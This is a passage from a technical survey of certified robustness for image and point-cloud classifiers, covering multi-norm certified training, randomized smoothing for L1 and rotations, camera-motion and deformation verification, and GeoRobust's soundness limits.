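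In that case, robustness to L1 and L∞ changes also implies robustness for every norm between them. An affine margin that is positive on both balls is positive at every weighted average of their points, so it is positive on their convex hull. The hull contains a surprisingly large L2 ball. Let the margin at the image be m, with coefficients a₁, …, aₙ. The two guarantees mean that

m > ε₁ × (largest |aᵢ|) and m > ε∞ × (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|).

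The sum of the squares a₁² + … + aₙ² is at most the largest |aᵢ| times the sum of all the |aᵢ|. Multiplying the two inequalities therefore gives

m² > ε₁ε∞ × (a₁² + … + aₙ²),

so the network is robust to L2 changes of up to √(ε₁ε∞). The same argument gives a radius of ε₁^(1/p) × ε∞^(1−1/p) for any p in between. Croce and Hein derived the exact radius of the largest ball in the hull, which is slightly larger when ε₁/ε∞ is not a whole number.

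The digit experiments used ε₁ = 1 and ε∞ = 0.1, which gives an L2 radius of 0.316 if the network is affine on the convex hull of the L1 and L∞ balls. Otherwise, the two guarantees cover only the balls, and the largest L2 ball inside their union has a radius of about 0.105.

The hull result motivates the training, but the certified figures come from running a verifier separately for each norm. The L1 verifier was based on linear relaxations. The table gives results for the first 1,000 test images, except for clean accuracy, which is for the full test sets.

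| Dataset | L1 radius | Clean accuracy | L1 attack failed | L1 proved | L1, L2 and L∞ all proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 97.0% | 93.6% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 81.4% | 75.0% | 47.6% | 47.1% |
| Traffic signs | 3 | 84.0% | 50.3% | 48.5% | 47.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 53.0% | 43.6% | 36.6% | 35.4% |

On traffic signs, the verifier proved robust nearly every image that survived the L1 attack. Most other training methods gave no L1 guarantee, and the best reached 2% on CIFAR-10. Fashion-MNIST was an exception, because a network with certified training for L2 alone reached 80.2% for L1, well above MMR-Universal. But it reached only 13.2% for L∞, so few of its images were robust in all three norms.

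MMR-Universal provides these guarantees but lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nearly 24 points from the 76.7% that ordinary training gave. The certified L1 radius of 2 is also only a sixth of the radius of 12 that Croce and Hein later used for attacks.

### Training for several norms

Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) present a newer method, CURE, in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*. It trains on L2 and L∞ perturbations and uses L1 only for testing because, they argue, L1 bounds are looser and take longer to compute, and the software for them is less mature. MMR-Universal is earlier and trains on L1 directly, although they call CURE the first deterministic framework for multi-norm certified robustness.

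CURE searches for an adversarial example and then propagates a small box around it through the network. The box covers only a fraction of the allowed changes, so a low training loss is not a proof. The guarantee comes from running α,β-CROWN on the network after training.

One version, CURE-Joint, sums the losses for the two norms. CURE-Scratch uses the larger of the two losses and adds a term that makes the network's certified margins similar for both norms. It also uses helpful weight updates from ordinary training. CURE-Finetune starts from a network already trained for L∞. The table shows CIFAR-10 results, most of them on 1,000 images, with FGV as the verifier for rotation.

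| Training | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 1 | All three norms | Rotation 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 27.8% |
| L2 only | 78.6% | 0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0% | 36.6% |
| CURE-Joint | 51.3% | 23.9% | 34.0% | 38.6% | 21.4% | 35.0% |
| CURE-Scratch | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% | 34.2% |
| CURE-Finetune | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% | not reported |

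CURE clearly helps when a network must withstand all three kinds of change. But for L1 alone, the L2-only network is far better, with 75.8% certified and much higher clean accuracy. Making a network robust to L∞ changes of 8/255 seems to greatly reduce the L1 robustness it can achieve.

The gain on rotations is modest. CURE's 34% to 35% is higher than the L∞-only network's score, but slightly lower than the L2-only network's and far below the 63.2% of the network trained with CGT. For digit rotations of up to 30°, CURE-Scratch reached 51.0%, L∞ training alone 54.6% and CGT 94.2%. Jiang and colleagues emphasise averages over several transformations. These favour CURE partly because the L2-only network scored zero on the other two CIFAR-10 tests, which may reflect the verifier's settings. For one of those tests, which combines small rotations with shearing, Yang and colleagues' pieces gave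 pixel intervals about 84 times as wide as those for rotations of up to 10°. If Jiang and colleagues used the same pieces, the L2-only network had to be verified over much wider intervals on that test.

Training for rotation doesn't carry over to the norms either. On the CGT network trained for 10° rotations, α,β-CROWN certified only 1.6% of images for an L∞ radius of 2/255, compared with 61.2% on CURE-Scratch. For an L1 radius of 0.5, the figures were 38.0% and 74.6%. Some of these figures may be copying errors, because Jiang and colleagues report exactly 38.0% for L1 and 22.8% for L2 on all three of their CGT networks, and networks with different training are unlikely to have identical results.

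### Is a verifiable network worth the lost accuracy?

One objection to certified training is that it hides the verifier's weakness, since a high score may mean only that the network has learned to avoid whatever the verifier handles badly. FGV's scores on CIFAR-10 rotations support this view because they depend heavily on how the network was trained. Certified training is also harder to apply. *Position* (2025), a critique of certified robustness as a basis for security, points out that these methods worked for only a few types of network until recently. They also need an extra term in the training loss, so someone who already has a trained network would have to replace it.

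The usual reply is that a network nobody can verify gives no guarantee, however accurate it is. In Croce and Hein's experiments, adversarial training against all three norms produced an MNIST network that withstood the attacks on 95.1% of images, but the verifiers could not prove it robust in all three norms on any of them. The network trained with MMR-Universal withstood the attacks on only 87.6% of images, but the verifiers proved it robust in all three norms on 79.2%. A proof about that network is as valid as a proof about any other, because a verifier's soundness doesn't depend on how the network was trained.

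This reply is strong when no available verifier works on ordinary networks, but a better verifier can weaken it. For rotation alone, Super-DeepG can now prove adversarially trained networks about as robust as CGT networks, so the choice between them depends mainly on speed and clean accuracy. The case for certified training is stronger for combined transformations and for robustness to several norms at once, where the verifiers tested on other networks could not prove robustness for most images.

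## What does randomized smoothing certify instead?

Certified training changes a network so that a verifier can bound its neurons more tightly. Randomized smoothing instead runs the network on many randomly changed copies of an image and returns the class with the most votes, without bounding any neurons. The certificate applies to this whole procedure, called the smoothed classifier, rather than to the network itself. A small change to the image can shift the vote only slightly, however erratic the network is, so a class with a clear majority keeps it.

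### How far an L1 change can shift the vote

Suppose we add independent noise to every pixel, uniform between −λ and λ. The noisy copies then fill a box with sides of length 2λ around the image. If an attacker changes one pixel by δ, the box moves by δ and still covers a share 1 − |δ|/(2λ) of its old position. Changes of δ₁, …, δₙ to all the pixels leave an overlap of

(1 − |δ₁|/(2λ)) × … × (1 − |δₙ|/(2λ)) ≥ 1 − (|δ₁| + … + |δₙ|)/(2λ).

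Inside the overlap, the network receives the same noisy images with the same probability as before, so those votes stay the same. A class's share of the vote therefore moves by at most the L1 size of the change divided by 2λ. If the winning class has a share p above ½, it keeps its majority against every L1 change smaller than

2λ(p − ½).

With λ = 2 and 90% of the vote, the certified radius is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. The formula doesn't include the number of pixels or the network's weights, because the vote share has an L1 Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(2λ) for any network.

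More noise increases the radius for a given vote, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, so the network has to learn to handle noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports results for three earlier smoothing methods on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 0.5. They certified 56% to 70% of images with networks trained on noisy images, but only 10% to 13% with ordinary training, which is about what guessing among ten classes would achieve.

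L∞ balls are the difficult case for smoothing. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* that the L∞ radius that methods using only the vote shares can usefully certify must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pixel values. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, √n is about 388.

### Laplace or uniform noise

Earlier L1 certificates used Laplace noise, in which the probability density of a change z to one pixel is proportional to e^(−|z|/b). Moving the image by an L1 distance r changes the density of any noisy copy by at most a factor of e^(r/b). Lecuyer and co-authors used this idea from differential privacy to prove an early guarantee for smoothing. The basic version assumes the winner's share could shrink by this factor and the runner-up's could grow by it.

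Teng and co-authors later found the tight radius for Laplace noise. If the winning class has 90% of the vote, the other classes together have 10% and must grow fivefold to reach half, so the certified radius is b ln 5. The table compares these radii with the one for uniform noise when λ = 2, using b ≈ 0.82 to give the Laplace noise the same standard deviation.

| Winner's share of the vote | Laplace, basic privacy bound | Laplace, tight bound | Uniform |
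|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.31 | 1.60 |
| 99% | 1.88 | 3.19 | 1.96 |

Uniform noise gives a larger radius than Laplace noise until the vote reaches about 94%. Above that, Laplace noise gives the larger radius, because its radius keeps growing as the vote approaches 100%, while the uniform radius cannot exceed λ.

In experiments, uniform noise performed clearly better, probably because votes above 94% are rare when the noise is strong. Yang, Duan and colleagues reported the following certified accuracies for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a set of photos in 1,000 classes. Stability training also penalises the network for giving different outputs on clean and noisy copies of an image.

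| Dataset and noise | L1 radius 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48% | 40% | 26% | 19% | 14% |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55% | 49% | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| ImageNet, uniform with stability training | 60% | 55% | 48% | 43% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61% | 39% | 16% | 7% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70% | 59% | 43% | 27% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform with stability training | 70% | 60% | 47% | 39% | 28% |

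Nobody can run the network on every noisy copy, so these methods estimate the vote. Yang, Duan and colleagues used 64 copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower limit on its share, with 99.9% confidence. They treated all the remaining votes as belonging to a single rival, so a class with less than half the vote gets no certificate even if it is far ahead of the others.

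### An L1 certificate without sampling

*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) removed the need for sampling by using random thresholds instead of added noise. Each pixel gets a threshold between 0 and 2λ, which splits the range of pixel values, 0 to 1, into two parts. The pixel then takes the midpoint of the part it falls in. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, a pixel at 0.5 becomes 0.6, the midpoint between 0.2 and 1. A threshold above 1 doesn't split the range, so the pixel becomes 0.5 whatever its original value.

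Changing a pixel by δ affects the result only if the threshold falls between the old and new values, which happens with probability |δ|/(2λ). The probability that any pixel comes out differently is at most the sum of these probabilities. This gives the same Lipschitz constant as uniform noise, but the bound holds even if the thresholds depend on each other.

Levine and Feizi could therefore derive every threshold from one random number. They add a fixed offset for each pixel and wrap the result around at 2λ. Ordinary image files store pixel values in steps of 1/255, so only 2λ × 255 values of the random number need checking. With λ = 2, running the network on all 1,020 changed copies of the image gives the exact vote. Independent thresholds would give 1,020^3,072 combinations for a CIFAR-10 image.

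The offsets keep the copies informative. If every pixel had the same threshold and λ were 2, three quarters of the copies would be uniformly grey.

Added noise doesn't allow the same shortcut. Suppose that λ = ½, two pixels receive the same noise, and the network chooses class A exactly when the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.4. The shared noise cancels out of the difference, so A gets every vote on the image (0.8, 0.2) and none on (0.6, 0.4). The L1 distance between these images is 0.4, so the formula for independent noise would limit the change in A's share of the vote to 40 percentage points.

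Exact vote shares also let us certify a prediction when no class has a majority. If the two leading classes have 45% and 15% of the vote and λ = 2, no change to the input with an L1 norm below 0.6 can close the gap.

On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's method raised the best certified accuracy over their own run of the uniform-noise method, from 60.4% to 63.1% at radius 1 and from 27.1% to 36.5% at radius 4. They chose the best of 15 noise levels for each radius, so no single classifier achieves all of these figures. The classifier behind the 36.5% has a clean accuracy of only 55.0%. On ImageNet, their method did better at all three noise levels they tested.

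At moderate noise levels, most of the gain came from eliminating the estimation error. At high noise levels, the thresholds themselves helped more, because the network only has to learn to ignore the value 0.5, whereas added noise produces a wide range of uninformative values. At the highest noise level, certification took 0.41 seconds per image instead of 13.44, because it used about 3,090 runs instead of 100,000.

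None of these formulas uses the limits on pixel values. Because no pixel can change by more than 1, an attacker has to spread an L1 change of 1.6 over at least two pixels, and the product formula then gives a larger overlap. With λ = 2, this raises the certified radius from 1.6 to 1.8 for a 90% vote and from 1.96 to 2.37 for a 99% vote. This calculation doesn't apply directly to Levine and Feizi's linked thresholds because the product formula requires independent noise. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) cites Voráček and Hein (2023), who used the pixel limits to improve L1 certificates.

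*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports much higher CIFAR-10 figures of 82.0% at radius 1, 78.4% at radius 2 and 76.1% at radius 3. Its method replaces the network near each image with a linear approximation and calculates how Laplace noise spreads through it. The paper describes its certificates as statistically sound, but they depend on this approximation, which counting votes doesn't require. Among the methods here that use only the network's predictions, Levine and Feizi's has the highest CIFAR-10 figure at radius 3, 42.7%.

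### Why noise on the angle is not enough

For rotation, the natural choice seems to be adding noise to the angle. The smoothed classifier would rotate the image by many random angles and take a vote. If two rotations always combined into one, an attacker's rotation would only shift the distribution of angles, and the overlap argument would work in one dimension. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the certified angle would be σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 30° and a 90% vote, that is about 38°.

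But software blends neighbouring pixels every time it rotates an image. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) points out that rotating an image by 15° twice therefore gives a different image from rotating it by 30° once. The attacker's rotation blends the pixels once, and the smoothed classifier's rotation blends them again. The network then votes on slightly different images from those it would receive for the original, so the overlap argument no longer applies.

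In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) first tried ignoring this difference. They attacked each ImageNet photo with the worst of 100 random rotations of up to 30°. Voting over 1,000 rotated copies raised accuracy from 56% to 76% without retraining the network, but gave no certificate.

To get one, they added a second vote inside the first. For each random angle, the classifier adds Gaussian noise to the pixels many times and takes a vote, which makes the answer for that angle robust to L2 changes of up to a radius E. If the difference between rotating twice and rotating once is smaller than E, it cannot change that answer. The numbers of samples multiply, so for digits, 200 angles with 10,000 noisy copies each require two million network runs per image.

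Finding a suitable E is difficult because the difference depends on the original image, but a deployed classifier receives only the attacker's rotated version. Fischer and colleagues therefore calculated an interval for each pixel of every original that could have produced the received image. For digits rotated by up to 10°, they certified that 81% of the attacked images get the same answer as their originals. For larger images, they instead estimated E from other images or from known test images, which gives a weaker guarantee for new inputs.

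For ImageNet, finding the worst difference over all the attacker's angles took too much computation, so they used the largest difference among randomly sampled angles. Their certified accuracy of 16% for rotations of up to 30° therefore holds only against random attacks. Certification required 500,000 network runs and about 400 seconds of smoothing per image. These figures come from a version of the paper corrected for a bug in the original program.

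### Covering the rotations with L2 balls

Li, Rimanic and colleagues rotate the original image by evenly spaced angles across the range instead of random ones. At each angle, they smooth the network with Gaussian pixel noise, which certifies an L2 ball around that rotated image. If these balls cover the whole curve of rotated images and the smoothed classifier predicts the same class in all of them, it is robust to every angle in the range.

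To check the coverage, they have to bound the L2 distance from any rotated image to the nearest sampled one. They do this with a finer set of angles and a Lipschitz constant. Super-DeepG bounds each pixel in a similar way, but here there is only one distance to bound for the whole image. The network doesn't have to run at the finer angles. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and a 90% vote at every sampled angle, the balls have a radius of about 0.64, so the largest distance must be smaller than that.

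Each angle can require up to 10,000 noisy copies. To save time, the program moves on to the next angle as soon as the radius is large enough, and it stops if any angle fails. Certifying an ImageNet photo for rotations of up to 30° still took an average of 2,358 seconds, or about 39 minutes.

On 500 ImageNet photos, the certified accuracy was 30.4%, and this guarantee covers every angle in the range. The smoothed classifier's clean accuracy was only 46.2%, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network. Under the strongest attacks tested, the smoothed classifier's accuracy was 37.8% and the ordinary network's was 37.0%, so in this case smoothing made robustness provable without making the classifier much harder to attack.

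The amount of noise has to balance the size of the balls against the accuracy of the network.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, ImageNet, rotation 30° |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55.6% | 9.8% |
| 0.5 | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| 1.0 | 32.2% | 20.0% |

Combining transformations reduces certified accuracy less with randomized smoothing than with many deterministic verifiers. When Li, Rimanic and colleagues added brightness changes of up to 20% and an L2 change of up to 0.05 to the 30° rotations, certified accuracy on ImageNet fell from 30.4% to 26.6%.

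To avoid a new derivation for each transformation, *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) trains a second network to imitate the transformation. This surrogate encodes the image and the angle separately, adds the two encodings and turns the sum into a transformed image. Noise on the angle therefore shifts the encoding. Two transformations still don't combine exactly, so the method adds extra noise inside the surrogate to compensate.

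The surrogate only approximates the real rotation, so Hao and colleagues reduce the certified radius by an amount that grows with the surrogate's error. This correction is sound only if the assumed error limit holds for every relevant image and angle, which is hard to prove for a trained network.

For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, GSmooth certified 65.6% of images, compared with 70.6% for TSS. Hao and colleagues suggest that TSS does better because its Lipschitz bound is specific to rotation. GSmooth's advantage is that it also covers transformations such as rotational blur, for which it certified 39.7% of CIFAR-10 images. Hao and colleagues tested GSmooth on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but not on ImageNet.

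### What the guarantee gives up

Randomized smoothing certifies the smoothed classifier, not the network inside it. The smoothed classifier takes a majority vote over the network's answers on randomly perturbed copies of an image. The network may still misclassify a slightly changed image, as long as it classifies most of the random copies correctly. The guarantee covers only predictions made by this vote, and each prediction usually takes hundreds or thousands of network runs instead of one.

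A certificate based on sampling can also be wrong. At 99.9% confidence, up to about one certificate in a thousand may fail by chance, and at the 99% confidence level that Fischer and colleagues used, up to one in a hundred may. A sound deterministic verifier has no such failure rate. Levine and Feizi's method has none either, but it covers only images whose pixel values are multiples of 1/255.

These differences make it misleading to rank smoothing and deterministic verifiers by certified accuracy alone. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, Li, Rimanic and colleagues list 70.6% for TSS and 62.5% for DeepG. But Super-DeepG left almost no images undecided on the network from the DeepG experiments, so the gap comes mostly from the classifiers rather than from imprecision in the verifier. The images also differ, because TSS blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture.

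The closest comparison for L1 is on CIFAR-10 at radius 2, where both methods give deterministic guarantees. A network trained with MMR-Universal, Croce and Hein's method, reached 36.6% certified accuracy and 53.0% clean accuracy. Levine and Feizi's classifier reached 51.3% and 68.0%, but it needs about 2,650 network runs for each prediction, while the MMR-Universal network needs one. The comparison doesn't show which method bounds a network more precisely, because Levine and Feizi never bounded the network inside their classifier.

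## Do the methods work for large images, camera motion and 3D rotation?

Most of the deterministic proofs for rotation cover in-plane rotation of images 28 or 32 pixels wide. A camera on a car or an aircraft also tilts, swings to the side and moves forward, and in-plane rotation cannot reproduce the resulting changes in the image. Researchers have extended linear bounds to several of these cases, but mostly with small images and small movements.

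### Camera motion in front of a flat scene

A homography maps one picture of a flat surface, such as a road sign or a runway, to another taken from a different camera position. It keeps straight lines straight but can make parallel lines converge. Durand and colleagues derived its formula from the camera's position, angles and focal length. Like the rotation formulas, it gives a source point in the old picture for each pixel of the new one.

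Yaw, in which the camera swings to the side, shows how this works. Let u and v be a pixel's horizontal and vertical distances from the image centre, and let f be the focal length, all in pixel widths. The pixel's column lies at an angle a = arctan(u/f) from the camera's axis. After a yaw of ψ, the pixel comes from the point

u′ = f tan(a + ψ)

v′ = v cos a / cos(a + ψ).

With f = 50 and a yaw of 5°, the horizontal shift is 4.4 pixels at the centre and 4.6 pixels at u = 10. Vertical distances in the source grow by 2.2% at u = 10 and shrink by 1.3% at u = −10, so parallel lines converge.

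The method then fits and shifts lines as Batten and colleagues do. The new difficulty is the Lipschitz constant, because the coordinate u′ changes at a rate of f/cos²(a + ψ) per radian, which grows without limit as a + ψ approaches 90°. For the cameras that Durand and colleagues modelled, reaching 90° would take a yaw of at least 72°. Over a range of a few degrees, the rate is finite and is highest at one end. In April 2026, Durand and colleagues corrected their code, which had omitted the slope of the bounding line from the constant and could therefore have produced unsound bounds.

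If the camera only turns, the formula holds for any scene. If it also moves, near and far objects shift by different amounts, so the formula holds only if the scene is flat and nothing blocks the view.

Durand and colleagues tested networks from the verification competition on 100 images per dataset. The digit network in the table has two layers of 256 ReLUs, and the traffic-sign images are 30 × 30 pixels.

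| Camera movement | Effect on the image | Digits proved | CIFAR-10 proved | Traffic signs proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, up to 5° | In-plane rotation | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, up to 5° | Perspective | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, up to 5° | Perspective | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, up to 1 m | Perspective | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, up to 1 m | Shearing | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, up to 1 m | Vertical scaling | 53% | 24% | 0% |

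Calculating the pixel bounds took an average of 42 seconds for digits and 31 minutes for CIFAR-10. VENUS then took 8 seconds for digits and 41 seconds for CIFAR-10. On traffic signs, it took nearly an hour and a half and ran out of time in 178 cases.

The low shares of images proved robust don't establish Durand and colleagues' conclusion that such networks can be highly vulnerable to camera movement, because VENUS can report counterexamples that no camera movement produces, and there are no attack results for comparison. The share of digits proved robust to yaw fell from 76% at 1° to 25% at 5° and zero at 10°, but the bounds also loosen over wider ranges. Splitting the range, which Durand and colleagues describe as the usual remedy, might allow more digits to be proved robust.

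They also trained a small residual network to tell pilots whether a runway is visible, on images scaled down to 32 × 32 pixels. VENUS certified only 16% of the test images for movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°. The training did not aim for robustness, although it included random rotations and changes of perspective.

Hu and co-authors had earlier certified networks against camera motion with pixel-wise smoothing, a form of randomized smoothing. Durand and colleagues point out that this method needs a point cloud of the scene, which is a list of points with their positions in space. The point cloud records how far away each surface is, so the scene does not have to be flat, but someone has to measure the scene first. The homography method needs only the camera's geometry and the position of one plane.

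### Several moving objects in one view

A homography moves the whole picture at once, but objects in front of a fixed camera can each move differently. When a neural network controls a machine from the picture, each action also changes the next picture. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) handled both complications in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* for three simulated machines: a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole, and Acrobot, a two-link arm.

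They cut the scene into objects and gave each one its own transparency mask and geometric transformation. In Acrobot, the first link only rotates, while the second rotates and also shifts with the end of the first. DeepG bounds each object's pixels and mask as functions of the joint angles. The verifier then blends the layers. Where an object of brightness y covers a background of brightness b, and the mask has the value α, the pixel is

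αy + (1 − α)b.

CROWN bounds these products and propagates the bounds through the controller and the machine's equations of motion. This gives a box containing every state the machine can reach one step later, and that box is the starting set for the next step.

The controllers had six fully connected layers and took colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels as input. At that size, bounding the images for one step took 4.3 seconds for the pendulum, 17.3 for the cart and 26.2 for Acrobot. Acrobot took 4.9 seconds at 25 × 25 pixels, so the time increased about fivefold for 16 times as many pixels.

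The boxes stayed informative for several steps but widened with each one, most of all for the angle of Acrobot's second link. They were also looser for larger images. The cause is unclear because Estornell and colleagues trained a separate controller for each image size, and some controllers may behave less predictably. The method needs the equations of motion and a scene that separates cleanly into objects. These requirements suit a simulator, but a guarantee for a real camera would also require proof that the simulated pictures match the real ones.

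### A separate displacement for every pixel

*Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader and colleagues, 2020) lets every pixel move independently. A vector field assigns each pixel a displacement of at most δ pixel widths, and interpolation at the displaced point gives the new brightness. Rotations and shifts are special cases. A digit image then has 1,568 parameters, two for each pixel, so dividing their ranges into pieces is infeasible.

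If each pixel's displacement is independent of the others, a box contains exactly the greyscale images that can occur. Between four neighbouring pixels, the interpolated brightness has the form A + Bv + Cw + Dvw, where v and w are the coordinates of the source point. When each coordinate can change by up to δ, the extremes lie at corners of the region the point can reach, so a few evaluations give the pixel's exact brightness range. Each combination of values within these ranges corresponds to some vector field.

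Many of those images look badly pixelated, so Ruoss and colleagues added a smoothness constraint that limits the difference between neighbouring pixels' displacements to γ in each direction. The box then contains images that no smooth displacement can produce, so the verifier has to connect the pixels to their displacements. It bounds each pixel above and below by a plane in its two displacement coordinates, then adds the smoothness constraints to a linear program.

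In their example, a proof requires x₁ − x₀ − 0.125 to be positive. The exact ranges are 0 to 0.25 for x₀ and 0.25 to 0.75 for x₁, so intervals give a lower bound of −0.125. Let v and w be the horizontal displacements of the two pixels, each between −0.5 and 0.5. The planes are

x₀ ≤ 0.125 + 0.25v and x₁ ≥ 0.5 + 0.5w.

Substituting them gives 0.25 + 0.5w − 0.25v, which still has a minimum of −0.125, at w = −0.5 and v = 0.5. If v and w can differ by at most 0.25, that combination is impossible and the minimum rises to 0.0625. The planes help only when combined with the smoothness constraint, because the two pixels share no parameters.

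The table shows the share of images certified for δ = 0.4. The networks are small and convolutional, trained adversarially on MNIST and for verifiable bounds on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and verifier | No smoothness limit | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DeepPoly | 6% | 40% | 75% | 77% |
| MNIST, mixed-integer | 89% | 91% | 98% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepPoly | 31% | 32% | 35% | 37% |
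| CIFAR-10, mixed-integer | 38% | 46% | 67% | 69% |

On MNIST, the mixed-integer verifier proved 89% of the images robust even without the smoothness limit, so DeepPoly's 6% was low mostly because its bounds inside the network were loose. The smoothness limit compensated for much of that looseness by shrinking the input set.

Ruoss and colleagues also tested a residual network with 108,000 neurons. Setting γ to 0.1 raised the share of images DeepPoly verified from 72% to 76%, but increased the time per image from 77 to 394 seconds. The displacements are also small. A rotation of about 1.7° is enough to move the corner pixels of a digit image by 0.4 pixels in one direction.

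### Rotating point clouds

Laser scanners on vehicles produce point clouds instead of images, and rotating a point cloud needs no interpolation. A rotation by θ about the vertical axis changes a point's first coordinate from x to x cos θ − y sin θ, which varies smoothly with θ.

In *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021), Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues used this smoothness in 3DCertify, which they describe as the first verifier for point cloud models. 3DCertify takes the tangent to the curve at the middle of the angle range and uses interval arithmetic on the second derivative to bound how far the curve can be from the tangent. Shifting the tangent up and down by these bounds gives two lines that are guaranteed to enclose the curve, without the sampling and search that DeepG needs.

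For a point with x = y = 1 and angles from −90° to 90°, the tangent is 1 − θ, with θ in radians. The error limits are −2.47 and 1.23, so the lines are 3.7 apart, which is worse than plain intervals, which keep the coordinate between −1 and 2. But the gap between the lines shrinks with the square of the angle range. For angles from −1° to 1°, the lines are 0.00015 apart, while the interval is 0.035 wide.

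Like boxes around pixels, boxes around the points fail because they let each point move separately, even though all the points rotate together. The table shows how much this matters for PointNet, a network that classifies objects such as chairs and aeroplanes. Lorenz and colleagues used 64 points per object and divided each angle into 2° pieces. The percentages are shares of correctly classified objects. The third column uses the implicit splitting from Semantify-NN.

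| Rotation, in either direction | Intervals | Implicit splitting | Tangent lines | DeepG's lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One axis, 60° | 54.3% | 80.4% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Two axes, 10° | 3.3% | 4.3% | 73.9% | 73.9% |
| Three axes, 2° | 1.1% | 1.1% | 69.6% | 72.8% |
| Three axes, 5° | 0% | 1.1% | 58.7% | 58.7% |

The tangent lines are nearly as precise as DeepG's here and much faster to calculate. For a combination of twisting, tapering and rotation, they took 65 milliseconds, compared with 65 seconds for DeepG's. The tangent lines lose precision on some strongly curved transformations. For one combination of twisting and rotation, they proved 7.6% of the objects robust, compared with 16.3% for DeepG's lines.

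Calculating the tangent lines for a scan of 300,000 points took a tenth of a second, but that doesn't mean 3DCertify can verify a network on such a scan. PointNet calculates 1,024 features for every point, then takes the maximum of each feature over all the points. DeepPoly's upper bound for a maximum is a constant, the largest value that any input can reach, so the bound no longer varies with the rotation angle.

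Lorenz and colleagues replaced this constant with a sloping bound. If one input lies between −1 and 0.25 and another, x₂, lies between 0 and 1, their maximum is at most 0.25 + 0.75x₂, instead of 1. The time needed to find such bounds grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so 3DCertify takes the maximum over small groups and combines the results. For single-axis rotations of 3° without splitting, the sloping bound raised the share of objects verified from 51.1% to 66.7% with 256 points and from 28.1% to 37.1% with 1,024. With 64 points, the share was 93.5%, and verification took 56 to 119 seconds per object, depending on the group size.

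*TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) later applied randomized smoothing to point clouds. Smoothing suits rotations of point clouds better than rotations of images. Two rotations about the same axis exactly equal one rotation by the sum of their angles, so adding noise to the angle gives a certificate directly, with no interpolation error to bound. Rotations about different axes also combine into a single rotation, but their angles don't simply add, so the method needs extra sampling.

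Chu and colleagues certified 69.2% of objects for any 3D rotation of up to 10°. For twists of up to 20°, they certified 83.8%, compared with 20.3% for 3DCertify. Their guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence, while 3DCertify's is deterministic.

### GeoRobust and ImageNet networks

None of these deterministic methods has verified a standard ImageNet classifier. Super-DeepG scaled only to TinyImageNet, and the ImageNet certificates from TSS rely on smoothing. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents GeoRobust, which analyses ImageNet networks in seconds. It treats the network as a black box and searches only the geometric parameters.

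GeoRobust runs the network at the centre of the parameter range, divides the range into thirds along each parameter and runs the network at the new centres. It then picks the resulting boxes most likely to contain a lower margin, those with a low margin at the centre or a large unexplored volume, and divides them again. A graphics processor can run the network at many centres at once.

The table shows five of the 18 networks that Wang and colleagues tested. Each image could rotate by up to 20°, change size by up to 10% and shift by up to 22.4 pixels in each direction.

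| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the search | Reported as verified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 22 million | 64.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% | 3.1 s |
| ResNet101 | 45 million | 80.0% | 54.2% | 48.2% | 5.8 s |
| Swin | 88 million | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% | 5.4 s |
| Large ViT | 300 million | 83.4% | 49.2% | 40.2% | 10.4 s |
| Large BEiT | 230 million | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% | 10.5 s |

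The accuracy under the search is a valid upper limit on robustness, but the verified share is less secure. GeoRobust reports an image as verified when

(lowest margin found) − (steepest slope seen) × (size of the box where that margin occurred)

is positive. The steepest slope between points that the search has visited can be smaller than the true Lipschitz constant. If the margin is 1 at every angle tried, all the observed slopes are zero and the estimated lower bound is also 1, even if the margin drops below zero between two of those angles. The formula also assumes that the true minimum lies in the box with the lowest margin found. GeoRobust is therefore not sound in the sense that DeepG is.

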